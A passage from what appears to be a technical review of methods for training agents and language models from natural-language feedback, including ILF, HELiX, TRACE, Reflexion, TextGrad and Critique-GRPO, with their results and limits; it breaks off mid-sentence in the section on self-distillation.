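- The teacher describes the same behaviour in the same way, with the same probabilities, throughout.

The last of these is doubtful for people, since the shape-game teachers changed what they typed as their learners improved. The bound also depends less on the number of phrases only when F is small. If F allows any vector for any phrase, log |F| grows with the number of phrases, and the agent must learn each one separately. LORIL also has to find the highest-scoring response, which is hard when there are a trillion responses. Misra and colleagues suggest sampling a few promising responses and choosing among those, but they did not study how well this works.

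In a synthetic test that met the assumptions, LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the best simpler method. Its advantage was 4.8% in a second test, where the agent had to pick the image that matched an instruction and the teacher's distribution did not have low rank. These are small gains in small experiments, with three and five runs, and the instructions in the second came from templates. Misra and colleagues did not design either task to make exploration difficult, and the bonus should help most when exploration is difficult.

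### Rewriting an answer to fit the critique

Hindsight instruction keeps the behaviour and changes the request. The opposite approach keeps the request and changes the behaviour, which suits corrective remarks better. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, developed this approach for language models, building on a smaller study from 2022. They call it imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF. For summaries, it works as follows:

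1. A model summarises a text, and a person writes a critique, such as "The summary misses the motive."
2. A language model reads the text, the summary and the critique, and writes several new summaries.
3. A language model estimates the probability that each new summary incorporates the critique, and the method keeps the one with the highest probability.
4. Supervised training makes the original model more likely to produce that summary from the text alone.

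The cycle can then start again with the improved model.

The probabilistic justification starts from an ideal model, which would write each summary y with probability proportional to exp(β R(y)), where R(y) is the summary's quality. Jeon and colleagues used the same formula for a person choosing among options. The best way to match the ideal model would be to train on samples from it, but nobody can draw them. *Importance sampling* instead draws samples from a distribution that is easier to sample from, and weights each one by its probability under the ideal model divided by its probability under the easier distribution. In ILF, the easier distribution is the whole process of drafting, criticising and rewriting.

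Nobody can compute the probability of a rewrite under that process either, so Scheurer and colleagues assume it is the same for every rewrite, which makes the weights depend only on quality. If β is 10, three rewrites that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 get 72%, 27% and 1% of the weight. Scheurer and colleagues let β grow without limit, which gives the best rewrite all of the weight and leads to step 4.

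The derivation gives a reason for the procedure, but its steps are loose. The rewriting model assigns some rewrites higher probability than others. Scheurer and colleagues present ILF's aim of a varied distribution of good outputs as an advantage over reinforcement learning, which looks for the single best policy. But with β unlimited, each text contributes only one example. Step 3 measures whether a summary follows the critique, which is the same as quality only if the critique was good.

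In the test of ILF, annotators wrote a critique of the most important fault in each of 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. The data and the human evaluations together cost $40,000. Other people compared different kinds of rewrite with the first drafts to see where any improvement came from.

| Rewrite | Preferred to the first draft | Fixed the main fault in the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
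| With the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

About half of the final gain came from asking the model to improve its summary, and the rest came from the critique and the selection. Fewer than 60% of the selected rewrites fixed the main fault, whereas people who wrote a summary from scratch without seeing the critique avoided it 74.0% of the time. The selection step was also weak. In an earlier check, the summary the language model chose beat a random one 56% of the time, while always choosing the longest won 65% of the time.

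Scheurer and colleagues then trained GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, on the selected rewrites. Evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% when the same model was trained on human summaries and 27.3% when it was trained on the first drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 2.4-point lead over training on human summaries could easily be chance, although it also appeared with smaller training sets. Still, training on the rewrites worked about as well as training on the human summaries, which were better texts. Scheurer and colleagues found evidence that rewrites are easier for the model to imitate.

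A reward model trained on comparisons did better than any of these when it picked the best of 64 summaries, though this required generating all 64 each time. Combining it with ILF gave summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 50.8% of the time. In this experiment, language feedback was useful alongside comparisons but did not replace them. A companion paper led by Chen applied the same method to computer programs, and Scheurer and colleagues report that it performed strongly there too.

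The results also depended on who wrote the critiques. In the 2022 study, the researchers wrote them and often said what the new summary should contain. A model trained with 100 of these critiques beat the instruction-tuned model that had written the first drafts. A model trained with 100 critiques from hired annotators, which were more varied, did worse than the instruction-tuned model. So an agent that learns from rewrites benefits most from people who already know how to phrase a correction.

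In 2023, only the largest GPT-3 models could follow a critique. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 8.2% of the time. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that even the smaller model they tested fixed most planted errors after a remark. The tasks differ, but this suggests that a model no longer has to be among the largest to revise text as instructed.

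Language models have also been used as critics. *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), which Scheurer and colleagues mention, trained a chat assistant on rewrites that followed a model's own critiques. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) used a small feedback model to identify desirable behaviour, which an instruction-following agent then learned to imitate. On three benchmarks, this method beat both plain imitation of demonstrations and the use of a large language model as the expert. It also carried over to new environments without new demonstrations. The feedback model can generate explanations for its judgements, so a person can check the examples before training. More recent work often uses critiques inside reinforcement learning instead of turning them into examples to imitate.

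### Correcting a robot while it moves

A summary can be critiqued after it is written, but a robot that is about to knock over a vase needs correcting immediately. *No, to the Right* (2023) presents LILAC, a system for robot arms under shared autonomy, where the person and the robot control the arm together. Earlier such systems accepted one instruction for the whole task, such as picking up a book and inserting it into a bookshelf. With LILAC, the user can also say "Tilt down a little bit!" at any point, and the robot adapts immediately.

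A corrective remark labels the robot's next movement. This avoids some of the credit assignment problem, because the robot doesn't have to guess which past action the user disliked, though it does have to allow for having moved while the user was talking. Grounding is harder, because "to the right" depends on where the arm is, and perhaps on where the speaker is standing. The correction also applies only to that movement. "Tilt down a little" is right for one book at one angle, but an arm that always tilted down afterwards would get the next book wrong.

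In QuickLAP, the 2025 system described earlier, each correction changes the weights and so affects how the car treats the next cone. But QuickLAP needs a list of features, unlike an arm that only follows the words.

### What a label leaves out

Some kinds of feedback convert into labels better than others. Corrections convert best, because they refer to a better behaviour, which the agent only has to produce. "Good job" confirms that a behaviour suits the request, so the agent can store the request and behaviour as a pair. "Not a good move" gives it no pair to store, since it rules out one behaviour and leaves all the others. A description such as "yellow ones are bad" fits neither side of a hindsight pair. An agent could use it to revise its last choice, but that would give it only one example of a choice without yellow objects, whereas the regression would give yellow a lower weight on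 every later level.

Labels also leave out what people prefer but don't ask for. If the owner says only "Go and charge", the hindsight label "charge in the kitchen" is accurate and would help with later requests that mention the kitchen. But the label doesn't record that the owner dislikes finding the robot there, so the robot has no reason to go elsewhere the next time the owner says "Go and charge".

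The same problem affects the summary of the warehouse fire. A rewrite responding to "The summary misses the motive" might add the insurance claim, drop the day of the week and use a shorter sentence. Training on this rewrite makes all three changes more likely. The model needs many more examples, or earlier training on news stories, to learn that only the motive mattered.

Nguyen and colleagues found a clear case of this with their word-editing teacher, which saw only the words before and after an edit. If "embolden" becomes "emboldec", the teacher could say "replace all n with c" or "replace the last letter with c". Both fit, but only one matches the regular expression the agent wrote, and the other would teach it something false. They solved this by showing the teacher several words edited in the same way. If "now" also becomes "cow", the last-letter explanation no longer fits.

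## The view that a remark rules out hypotheses

An agent can learn from remarks by starting with many possible accounts of what the teacher wants and dropping the ones that the remarks contradict, much as the word-editing teacher needed a second example to rule out "replace the last letter with c" as the explanation of an edit. In the shape game, "yellow is bad" contradicts every code in which yellow objects gain points, and "top left would have been better" contradicts every code in which the learner's choice was the best on the screen. Even "squares matter most", which the regression could only turn into a higher weight for squares, contradicts every code in which another shape gains or loses the most. The agent needs no separate rule for each kind of remark, as long as it can tell which codes each remark contradicts.

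### Feedback without a visible reward

Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023), in *LLF-Bench*, named this problem "learning from language feedback" and built eight sets of tasks for testing agents on it. The agent receives instructions in words, acts, and gets feedback in words. The tasks range from writing poems with a set number of syllables per line to recommending films, parking a simulated car and operating a robot arm. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case, because a teacher can tell the agent to maximise its reward and then report the reward after each action. A program writes the feedback from templates and varies the wording, so that an agent can't succeed just by being tuned to one phrasing. The program also computes a reward, but only to grade the agent.

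*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of the problem that includes reinforcement learning, interaction-grounded learning, comparisons and demonstrations as special cases. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an action a from a finite set and receives a remark u, drawn from a distribution that depends only on a. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. Regret is defined in the usual way.

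A *hypothesis*, written η (eta), is a text that describes the task fully enough to settle the reward of every action and the remarks each action would draw. For a film recommender, it might be a description of the user's tastes. The theory makes three assumptions:

- The agent can work out what each hypothesis implies about rewards, written r_η(a), and the true hypothesis is among those it considers. If a hypothesis says that the user likes recent fantasy films, the agent can judge whether a given film would suit.
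- The agent has a *hypothesis verifier*, a function ℓ(a, u, η) that gives a loss between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if η is consistent with hearing u after a, and higher if it is not.
- The feedback is *unbiased*. Over all the remarks that a true hypothesis would produce, no other hypothesis has a lower average loss.

The agent only has to judge whether a remark such as "The summary misses the motive" is compatible with a user who cares about nothing but length. It doesn't need a speaker model to estimate how likely a user would be to say it. Judging compatibility is usually easier, but it leaves all the interpretation to the verifier.

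Xu and colleagues illustrate the verifier with a coin that comes up heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. In each round, the agent bets on heads or tails and hears "match" or "miss". The verifier gives a loss of 1 to any hypothesis that makes the remark impossible. If the agent bets on heads and hears "match", the verifier rules out probability 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to a unit test in programming, because passing it shows only that nothing has contradicted the hypothesis yet.

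This verifier can never distinguish 0.1 from 0.5, since both allow every outcome. This does no harm here, because tails is at least as good a bet as heads under all three hypotheses. If the teacher adds that the coin seems to favour tails, a verifier that can interpret the comment can also rule out the fair coin.

A graded verifier can separate the hypotheses even with one-word remarks. Suppose it scores "match" as 1 and "miss" as 0, and each hypothesis's loss is the squared difference between that score and the chance of a match it predicts. If the true probability of heads is 0.1 and the agent keeps betting on heads, the average losses are 0.10 for the hypothesis 0, 0.09 for 0.1 and 0.25 for 0.5. The true hypothesis has the lowest average loss, as the third assumption requires. But until the coin first comes up heads, the hypothesis 0 has no loss and the true hypothesis has some, so an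 agent that kept only the hypothesis with the lowest loss so far would discard the true one.

### Counting the surprises that remain

How long learning takes depends on how much the remarks reveal about rewards. Xu and colleagues measure this with the *transfer eluder dimension*, which is roughly the number of actions whose rewards could each still surprise the agent after feedback on the others.

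The exact definition compares pairs of hypotheses. Suppose the agent has heard feedback on actions a₁ to aₙ. Take two hypotheses η and η′, and let η′ be the true one. For each past action aᵢ, let Dᵢ be the average loss of η on the remarks that η′ would produce, minus the lowest average loss that any hypothesis could achieve on them. A new action a is *ε-transfer dependent* on the past ones if, for every such pair,

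D₁ + … + Dₙ ≤ ε² implies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε.

A new action depends on past ones if any two hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from past feedback give it nearly the same reward. If some such pair does not, the action is independent of the past ones, and the agent could still be wrong about it. The dimension at tolerance ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, for some fixed tolerance of at least ε.

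The definition adapts the *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for agents that see rewards. Their version compares the two hypotheses' rewards on past actions, whereas Xu and colleagues use the verifier's losses. If a teacher replies with random text, the transfer eluder dimension is infinite, because the agent could repeat one action forever without learning its reward.

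### A hidden solution with five steps

The main example is a problem whose solution has L steps, with S options at each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With S = 10 and L = 5, there are 100,000 possible solutions. The problem's difficulty depends on what the teacher says about a wrong attempt.

| Teacher's reply | Kind of remark | Type in LLF-Bench | Order of difficulty | Here |
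|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | Evaluative, on the whole attempt | Current performance | S^L | 100,000 |
| "Step 3 is the first mistake" | Evaluative, on one step | Explanation of past behaviour | S × L | 50 |
| "Step 3 should have been this" | Corrective, for one step | Suggestion for future behaviour | L | 5 |
| The full solution | Corrective, for every step | Suggestion for future behaviour | Constant | 1 |

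An agent told only whether each attempt is right or wrong may have to go through 99,999 wrong solutions. If the teacher points out the first mistake, each wrong attempt eliminates one of the nine wrong options at that step, so the agent makes at most 45 wrong attempts over the five steps. If the teacher also corrects that mistake, the agent makes at most five wrong attempts, one per step. If the teacher gives the full solution after the first wrong attempt, the agent makes no more.

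The types in the table come from Cheng and colleagues, who drew on Shute's review of classroom feedback. Xu and colleagues use finer labels (reward, hindsight-negative, hindsight-positive and future-positive), which they credit to the same benchmark. "Hindsight" here means only that the remark concerns a past attempt, so a hindsight-positive remark is a correction and is unrelated to the hindsight instructions of the previous section.

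None of the four replies is descriptive, so suppose the teacher also says at the start that no correct step uses division. If four of the ten options at each step use division, six remain. The difficulty then falls from 100,000 to 7,776 for an agent that gets bare verdicts, and from 50 to 30 for one that is told where its first mistake is. It stays at five for an agent that gets corrections. In this problem, a description helps most when the other feedback is least informative.

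The kind of remark doesn't determine how useful it is, however. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, an agent guesses a hidden string of zeros and ones, and the teacher marks each digit right or wrong. This feedback is purely evaluative, but it reveals the whole answer because each wrong digit has only one alternative, so the dimension is 1. If the teacher said only whether the whole string was right, the agent might need more than a million attempts to find a string of 20 digits.

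The exponential gap also depends on the reward being all-or-nothing, which is the worst case for an agent that learns from scores. If the score were the number of correct steps, the agent could change one step at a time, see whether the score changed, and find the solution in fewer than 50 attempts. Words would therefore add much less to a detailed score than they do to the uninformative one in this example.

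### HELiX line by line

Xu and colleagues' algorithm is HELiX, short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration. It works as follows:

1. Start with every hypothesis and take an action at random.
2. Observe the remark on the last action.
3. Compute each surviving hypothesis's average loss over all the remarks so far. Drop any hypothesis whose average exceeds the lowest by more than a margin ε_t.
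4. For each possible policy, find the most reward it could miss out on under any surviving hypothesis. Choose the policy for which this worst case is smallest.
5. If the worst case is zero, the policy is optimal under every survivor, so follow it.
6. Otherwise, find the highest reward that any survivor promises for any action, and take that action.

Lines 2 to 6 repeat until round T. Line 6 follows the principle of optimism, as LORIL's bonus does. The agent earns a high reward if the promising hypothesis is true, and otherwise the feedback should help to show that it is false.

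Suppose the charging robot considers three hypotheses about its owner. Under the first, the owner wants it in the kitchen, so the kitchen is worth 1 and the other rooms 0. Under the second, the owner objects only to the kitchen, so the hall and the living room are each worth 1. Under the third, only the living room is worth 1. No room is best under all three, so the robot makes an optimistic choice and, say, drives to the kitchen. The owner says, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen." The verifier gives this remark a high loss under the first hypothesis, and line 3 drops that hypothesis. The living room is best under both that remain, so the robot goes there and stays, without needing to find out whether the owner would accept the hall.

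An agent without line 5 might keep exploring to find out. The check matters most when a teacher reveals only the best action, because an agent that tried to learn every reward would then never finish. Once the surviving hypotheses agree on a best action, they agree in every later round, because the set never gains hypotheses.

HELiX differs from giving a language model the conversation so far and asking what to do next. Xu and colleagues liken that method to acting on one hypothesis that fits the history well, without checking the alternatives. They conjecture that the method has no guarantee on regret in general.

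### What the regret bound says

The regret of HELiX after T rounds is at most of order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d,

ignoring logarithms of T. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension, and N is the number of hypotheses that differ noticeably under the verifier, so that paraphrases count once. A long list of hypotheses costs little. Going from a million of them to a million million raises the bound by about 19%.

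The T^(3/4) dependence is less impressive, since bandit algorithms that see their rewards typically achieve √T. After 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^(3/4) is 1,000. To halve its average regret per round, an agent needs 16 times as many rounds at the T^(3/4) rate, compared with four times as many at the √T rate.

The slower rate comes from the margin in line 3, which has to be wide enough that a run of unlucky remarks doesn't eliminate the true hypothesis. If we know only that the losses lie between 0 and 1, chance can move their total over T rounds by about √T. The margin on the total has to be about that wide, so some wrong hypotheses survive for a long time. The regret is of order √(d × margin × T), so a margin of √T makes it grow as T^(3/4).

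A squared loss, like the graded verifier's in the coin game, restores the √T rate. When two hypotheses make similar predictions, the difference between their losses fluctuates little by chance, so a much narrower margin is safe. Xu and colleagues prove this rate for the case where a known function turns each remark into a score and the reward is the average score. They say it also holds for other strongly convex losses. The proven case is close to the view that a remark is a score, so the faster rate is least certain for remarks with richer content.

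### When words are no harder than rewards

Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from language is no harder than learning from reward, provided that the feedback is *discriminative*. This means that whenever a false hypothesis gives an action the wrong reward, remarks on that action count against it. Formally, there is a constant C such that, for a true hypothesis η and any other hypothesis η′,

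(r_η(a) − r_η′(a))² ≤ C × (average loss of η′ on remarks about a, minus the lowest possible).

The proof starts from the longest sequence of surprising actions for an agent that learns from language. At each point in the sequence, two hypotheses disagree about the next reward even though the remarks so far have barely separated them. Because the feedback is discriminative, the remarks would have separated them if they had disagreed much about any earlier reward. So they nearly agree on all the earlier rewards, which means an agent that had seen only those rewards couldn't tell them apart, and the next action would surprise it too. Every sequence of surprising actions for the language learner is therefore also one for the reward learner, so the transfer eluder dimension, with the losses scaled by C, is at most the ordinary eluder dimension.

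Ordinary speech often breaks the condition. A user who answers everything with "thanks" breaks it and makes learning impossible. A teacher who always names the best action and never mentions the others also breaks it, but HELiX solves that problem in one step, even though the transfer eluder dimension is infinite if the other actions' rewards could be anything. Xu and colleagues conclude that their dimension isn't a lower bound, so a large value doesn't prove that a problem is hard. They leave a matching lower bound as an open question. They also point out that nobody can compute the dimension for a task in which a language model interprets the feedback, so researchers can use it to explain why one kind of feedback works better than another but not to predict how long a particular agent will take.

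The assumption about the verifier matters more in practice. Occasional misreadings are harmless if they cancel out on average. But if the true hypothesis's average loss can exceed the lowest by Δ, the bound gains a term of order √Δ in every round. With Δ = 0.01, this term is about a tenth of the highest possible reward per round, and more feedback doesn't reduce it.

The theory also covers only single-turn tasks. Situations may vary from round to round, but the agent's choices can't influence them, so the theory doesn't apply to a robot that starts each trip from wherever it last charged. The teacher's remarks must also depend only on the latest action, which excludes the people who judged the virtual dog by what they had seen it do before.

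### Battleship and Minesweeper

Nobody can list every text that might describe a task, so Xu and colleagues approximate HELiX with a language model. They ask the model for three hypotheses that fit the history and the best action under each. The model then rates every action from 0 to 1 under every hypothesis, which gives a grid of nine scores. If one action has the top score under all three hypotheses, the agent takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest score in the grid, breaking ties in favour of whatever the model wrote first.

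This version has no explicit verifier and relies on the model to propose only hypotheses that fit the feedback. The optimistic step is also weaker than in the theory. Each action is the model's best choice under one of the hypotheses, so three of the nine scores are usually close to 1, and the step has to choose among nearly tied actions.

They tested HELiX on two games with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from 2024. In Battleship, the agent had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it learned whether it had hit a ship and, if so, which type. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares on a grid, guided by numbers that show how many mines are next to a square. In both games, HELiX earned more hidden reward than an agent that wrote down one line of reasoning and acted on it. Its lead was largest in Minesweeper, where gathering information matters most.

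HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the simpler agent. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the result, because a version without the consensus check used about four and a half times as many tokens as the simpler agent and did worse than the full HELiX. In ten Battleship games that the researchers annotated by hand, the model's three hypotheses included the true one in about 96% of steps.

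These games test the theory only narrowly. Their feedback consists of hits, misses and numbers on a map, which leave little to interpret, and it includes none of the corrections or advice that the theory suggests are so valuable. The games also have a state, since a cell in Battleship is worth hitting only once. Xu and colleagues say their implementation depends on the model being able to choose the best action for a hypothesis and score actions fairly, which may not hold for every model. They are also unsure how well current models can propose plausible hypotheses from a history.

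### Testing a named requirement before relying on it

HELiX works with complete accounts of a task. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, split the account into separate requirements that an agent can learn one at a time. A user who rejects a list of films might say "I wanted something from the 90s". An agent could store each such requirement and recommend only films that meet them all. But if it misreads one remark, it will exclude every suitable film from then on.

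Li and colleagues distinguish two uses of a remark: *falsification*, which shows that an assumption is wrong, and *identification*, which names something the user wants. Suppose the agent is testing the assumption that the user wants films from the 1980s. "I wanted something from the 90s" does both, because it contradicts the assumption and names a better one. "I wanted a comedy" only names a missing requirement, and the assumption about the 1980s could still be true.

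Their algorithm, TRACE (Test-and-Refine Algorithm for Constraint Exploration), treats a named requirement as something to test:

1. It begins with an empty list of accepted requirements and picks one candidate, preferably one that the user's remarks have named.
2. It recommends something that meets the candidate and everything already on the list.
3. If the user's reply contradicts any of these requirements, it rejects the candidate.
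4. If the candidate survives a fixed number m of such recommendations, it joins the list.

Each list of accepted requirements is a node in a tree, and accepting another requirement moves the agent one level down. If a wrong candidate has a 20% chance of being contradicted in each test, it has a 3.5% chance of surviving 15 tests.

In one run that Li and colleagues print in full, the simulated user wanted television sports programmes from the 1980s. TRACE first tried "film", and the user's reply contradicted this and mentioned television, sport and the 1980s. TRACE then tested each of those three requirements for 15 rounds and accepted them all. The run took 46 rounds in total. The replies within each test were identical, so a person in the user's place would have given each answer 15 times, after saying everything useful in the first reply of the run.

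### The value of a name

Let H be the number of candidate requirements, K the number the user has, and p the probability that a contradictory reply names a missing requirement. If replies don't name missing requirements, TRACE picks candidates at random and may need to test on the order of H of them. If replies do, it may need to test on the order of K/p, regardless of H. In both cases, the total number of rounds is the number of candidates tested multiplied by the rounds per test, which depends on how readily wrong candidates draw contradictions.

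The constants in the proofs reduce this advantage. For three requirements and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee without names allows about 4.8H tests, and the one with names allows 473 even if p = 1. The guarantee with names is therefore smaller only when there are more than about 100 candidates. In practice, names helped with far fewer. Li and colleagues varied H in a form of Mastermind, where the agent has to guess a hidden row of three colours. With nine candidates, TRACE ran an average of 9.1 tests without names and 3.9 with them. With 60 candidates, it ran 50.8 and 18.1, and its success rate was 74% without names and 99% with them.

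The guarantee with names also needs two strong conditions that the guarantee without names doesn't. The agent must never extract a requirement that the user doesn't have, and every wrong candidate must be incompatible with what the user wants. The second condition holds for decades, because a film can't come from both the 1980s and the 1990s. It fails for overlapping genres, since a user who wants a comedy might be happy with one that is also a thriller.

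### Film recommendations

The most demanding comparison used the film task from LLF-Bench with 100 simulated users. In each round, an agent recommended three titles and received a reply about type, period, genre or age rating. The baselines were three ways of prompting a 4-billion-parameter language model: giving it the earlier exchanges, having it write reflections on failed attempts, or having it criticise and revise its own answers. Every method received the requirements from the replies in the same standard form.

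TRACE's final recommendation list satisfied 73% of users when it could make at most 20 lists per user, and 86% when it could make at most 60. The best baselines reached 42% and 48%. These results used five tests per requirement. With one test per requirement and a limit of 20 lists, TRACE satisfied 65% of users after an average of 4.4 rounds of feedback. This last result may matter most for human teachers, who would not give feedback 20 times.

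Some of TRACE's lead over the baselines probably comes from having a better source of films, not from how it used feedback. TRACE used no language model in this task. Hand-written rules interpreted the replies, and a program picked films that met the requirements, whereas the baselines relied on a small language model to come up with titles. Even when Li and colleagues took 60 independent answers from that model and counted a success if any was right, only 21% of users got a suitable list.

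A fairer test of the central idea used an agent that kept the same rules for interpreting replies but accepted every named requirement immediately. The best version of this agent satisfied 23% of users, while TRACE with its default settings satisfied 90%. Li and colleagues then replaced some of the named requirements with a wrong value of the same kind, such as the wrong decade.

| Named requirements replaced | TRACE | Accepting requirements immediately |
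|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Missing feedback reduced performance much less than wrong names did. When the researchers deleted half of the replies, the share of users for whom TRACE ever found a suitable list fell only from 95% to 93%.

In the corruption tests, the part of the program that detects contradictions still received the true replies. TRACE is only as reliable as this part, which is its equivalent of the hypothesis verifier. When Li and colleagues replaced its rules with the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate of the version without names fell from 51% to 12%, and to 8% when they asked the model to reason first. They didn't test a stronger model in this role.

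An agent can also learn the requirements and still fail to meet them. On 50 travel-planning requests, TRACE identified all the user's stated requirements 84% of the time with the small model and 86% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer system. The final plans passed every check 16% of the time with the small model and 90% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The feedback in all these experiments came from templates or automatic checks. Li and colleagues expect that hand-written rules won't be enough for freer language and leave that problem to future work.

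## The view that interpretation should be left to a language model

TRACE could interpret its users' replies with hand-written rules because a program had generated the replies from templates. People mix praise, correction and explanation freely. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including reviews, arguments and marked homework, and can already respond to such mixtures. On this view, designers should give the remark to the model as text and concentrate on making the remark's effect last, instead of writing a speaker model, a list of features or a verifier.

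The remark "The summary misses the motive" shows why this view is appealing. The regression would associate the motive with the negative tone and learn to avoid motives, whereas almost any current language model would add the motive. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give an example from programming in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and then told it "Don't include n." They recomputed the probability of each piece of its code with the remark in the prompt. The probabilities fell where the code set the end of the range and barely moved elsewhere, even though nobody had defined a feature for whether the range includes its last number.

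### Feedback kept in the context

A model's *context* is the text it reads before it answers. The simplest way to use a remark is to keep it in the context, as chat programs do. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the remark has no effect once the conversation ends.

*Reflexion* (2023) added a written memory that outlasts a single attempt:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt.
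3. If the attempt failed, a language model writes a short note on what went wrong.
4. The agent reads its notes before the next attempt.

This method turns a score into words, the reverse of the first view in this report. The 2023 paper reported that the method beat strong baselines by 22 points on household tasks in a text game, after 12 rounds of notes. It also gained 20 points on questions that need several facts and as much as 11 points on short Python programs. Developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that uses the same loop, keeps at most three notes and discards the oldest.

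A note is only the model's guess at the cause of a failure, and a wrong guess misleads the model on every later attempt in which it reads the note. Long histories of feedback also cause problems. Hübotter and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B nine programming questions so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of containing a correct one. With 2,750 attempts, the model found a solution 35.6% of the time when it could read the feedback on its earlier attempts, and 41.5% of the time when it started afresh each time and saw no feedback. The context filled up after about 1,000 attempts, and the program then had to drop the oldest feedback. Nine questions are too few for a general conclusion, but the result shows that a model with feedback in its context may not use it well.

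### Feedback turned into edits

An agent's instructions are also text, so a language model can revise them in response to a remark. TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2025, does this for multi-step systems. For example, one prompt might extract the facts from the story of the warehouse fire and a second might turn them into a summary. The user then says, "The summary misses the motive."

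1. A language model works out what the remark implies for the summary, which should have given the insurance claim.
2. It works backwards to the list of facts, which left the claim out.
3. It works back again to the first prompt, which never asked why anyone acted.
4. Another call rewrites that prompt to ask for motives.

The name comes from an analogy with gradients, the numbers an ordinary training algorithm uses to decide how to change each parameter, but here each "gradient" is a written criticism. Prompt-evolution methods also select among prompts. They keep several versions of a prompt, have a model propose changes based on recorded failures, and test each new version on a set of tasks. GEPA, also from 2025, keeps prompts that do best on at least one training example, so a prompt that is good at an unusual case survives.

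Edits of this kind can tell a model what somebody wants, but they may not supply a skill the model lacks. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested one such method, Feedback Descent, with an 8-billion-parameter model. On puzzles about working out who is lying, the unmodified model scored 5.8%, compared with 5.5% with Feedback Descent and 37.3% after ordinary training on rewards. On story writing, marked out of 10, Feedback Descent raised the score from 4.20 to 8.25, while reward training raised it to 6.83. On a broader writing test, however, Feedback Descent scored slightly below the unmodified model. These figures come from researchers proposing a rival method and cover only one text-editing algorithm.

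### Rewrites alongside a numerical reward

The remaining methods change the model's parameters. Their usual point of comparison is GRPO, a standard way to train language models on rewards alone. It samples several answers to a question, gives each a reward R of 1 or 0, and computes

A_i = R_i − average reward of the group.

Training makes answer i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if A_i is negative. When every answer in the group is wrong, every A_i is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

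Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, found that after GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. They then let it revise its failed solutions to these problems. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model fixed at least one answer on 7% of them, and adding the right final answer made no difference. A step-by-step critique from another language model, GPT-4o, raised the figure to 55%. The example critique in the paper marks one step of a geometry solution as correct and the next as wrong, explains why and recommends a different formula, so it is evaluative, corrective and descriptive at once.

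Their method, Critique-GRPO, first appeared in 2025 and builds these revisions into training:

1. The model writes seven answers to a question.
2. If all are wrong, the critic comments on each, and the model rewrites its answers with the comments in view.
3. The algorithm keeps one rewrite, preferably a correct one.
4. It gives every answer a reward of 1 or 0 and trains the model to produce the good ones from the question alone.

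With seven wrong answers and one correct rewrite, the average reward is 1/8. The rewrite gets A = 0.875 and each original answer gets −0.125, where plain GRPO would have given zero to everything. If we leave out the clipping that limits each step, the objective is

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i A_i Σ_t r_t(y_i) + (1/k) Σ_j A_j Σ_t ρ_t(y′_j).

The first sum covers the n original answers y_i and the second the k rewrites y′_j, and t runs over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each. For an original answer, r_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For a rewrite, ρ_t = p_t / (p_t + 0.1), where p_t is the probability the model gives the token without the critique as input. This gives a token with a probability of 0.1 about three times as much influence as one with a probability of 1, so training concentrates on tokens that are possible but unlikely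 under the model. The critique does not appear in the objective and affects training only through the rewrites it prompts.

Zhang and colleagues trained on 4,000 maths problems and tested on eight sets of questions in maths, science and general knowledge. Their headline gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points are measured against untrained models. The gain over the best reward-only method was 4.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.8 for Qwen3-8B. Two small contest sets, on which a single question moves the score by 2.5 or 3.3 points, account for more than four fifths of the 4.4-point gain and about two thirds of the 3.8-point gain.

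Much of the gain also depends on how the training uses the rewrites. For the smaller model, adding language feedback to reward-only training added 0.6 points, choosing better rewrites added 0.7, and giving unlikely tokens extra influence added 3.1. Critiques that consisted only of "The generated solution is incorrect" produced almost half of the lead over reward-only training, and explanations account for the rest. Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques made performance worse, so their content still matters.

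### The model that saw the feedback as teacher

A rewrite usually changes more than the remark asked for, and the model must spend time generating it. *Self-distillation* avoids the rewrite in its purest form. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's probabilities. Here teacher and student are the same model, except that only the teacher sees the feedback. In the method of Hübotter and colleagues, called SDPO, the student answers a question x with y, and a remark u comes back. The program puts u in the teacher's prompt and recomputes the probability of every token in the answer the student has already written. Training then minimises

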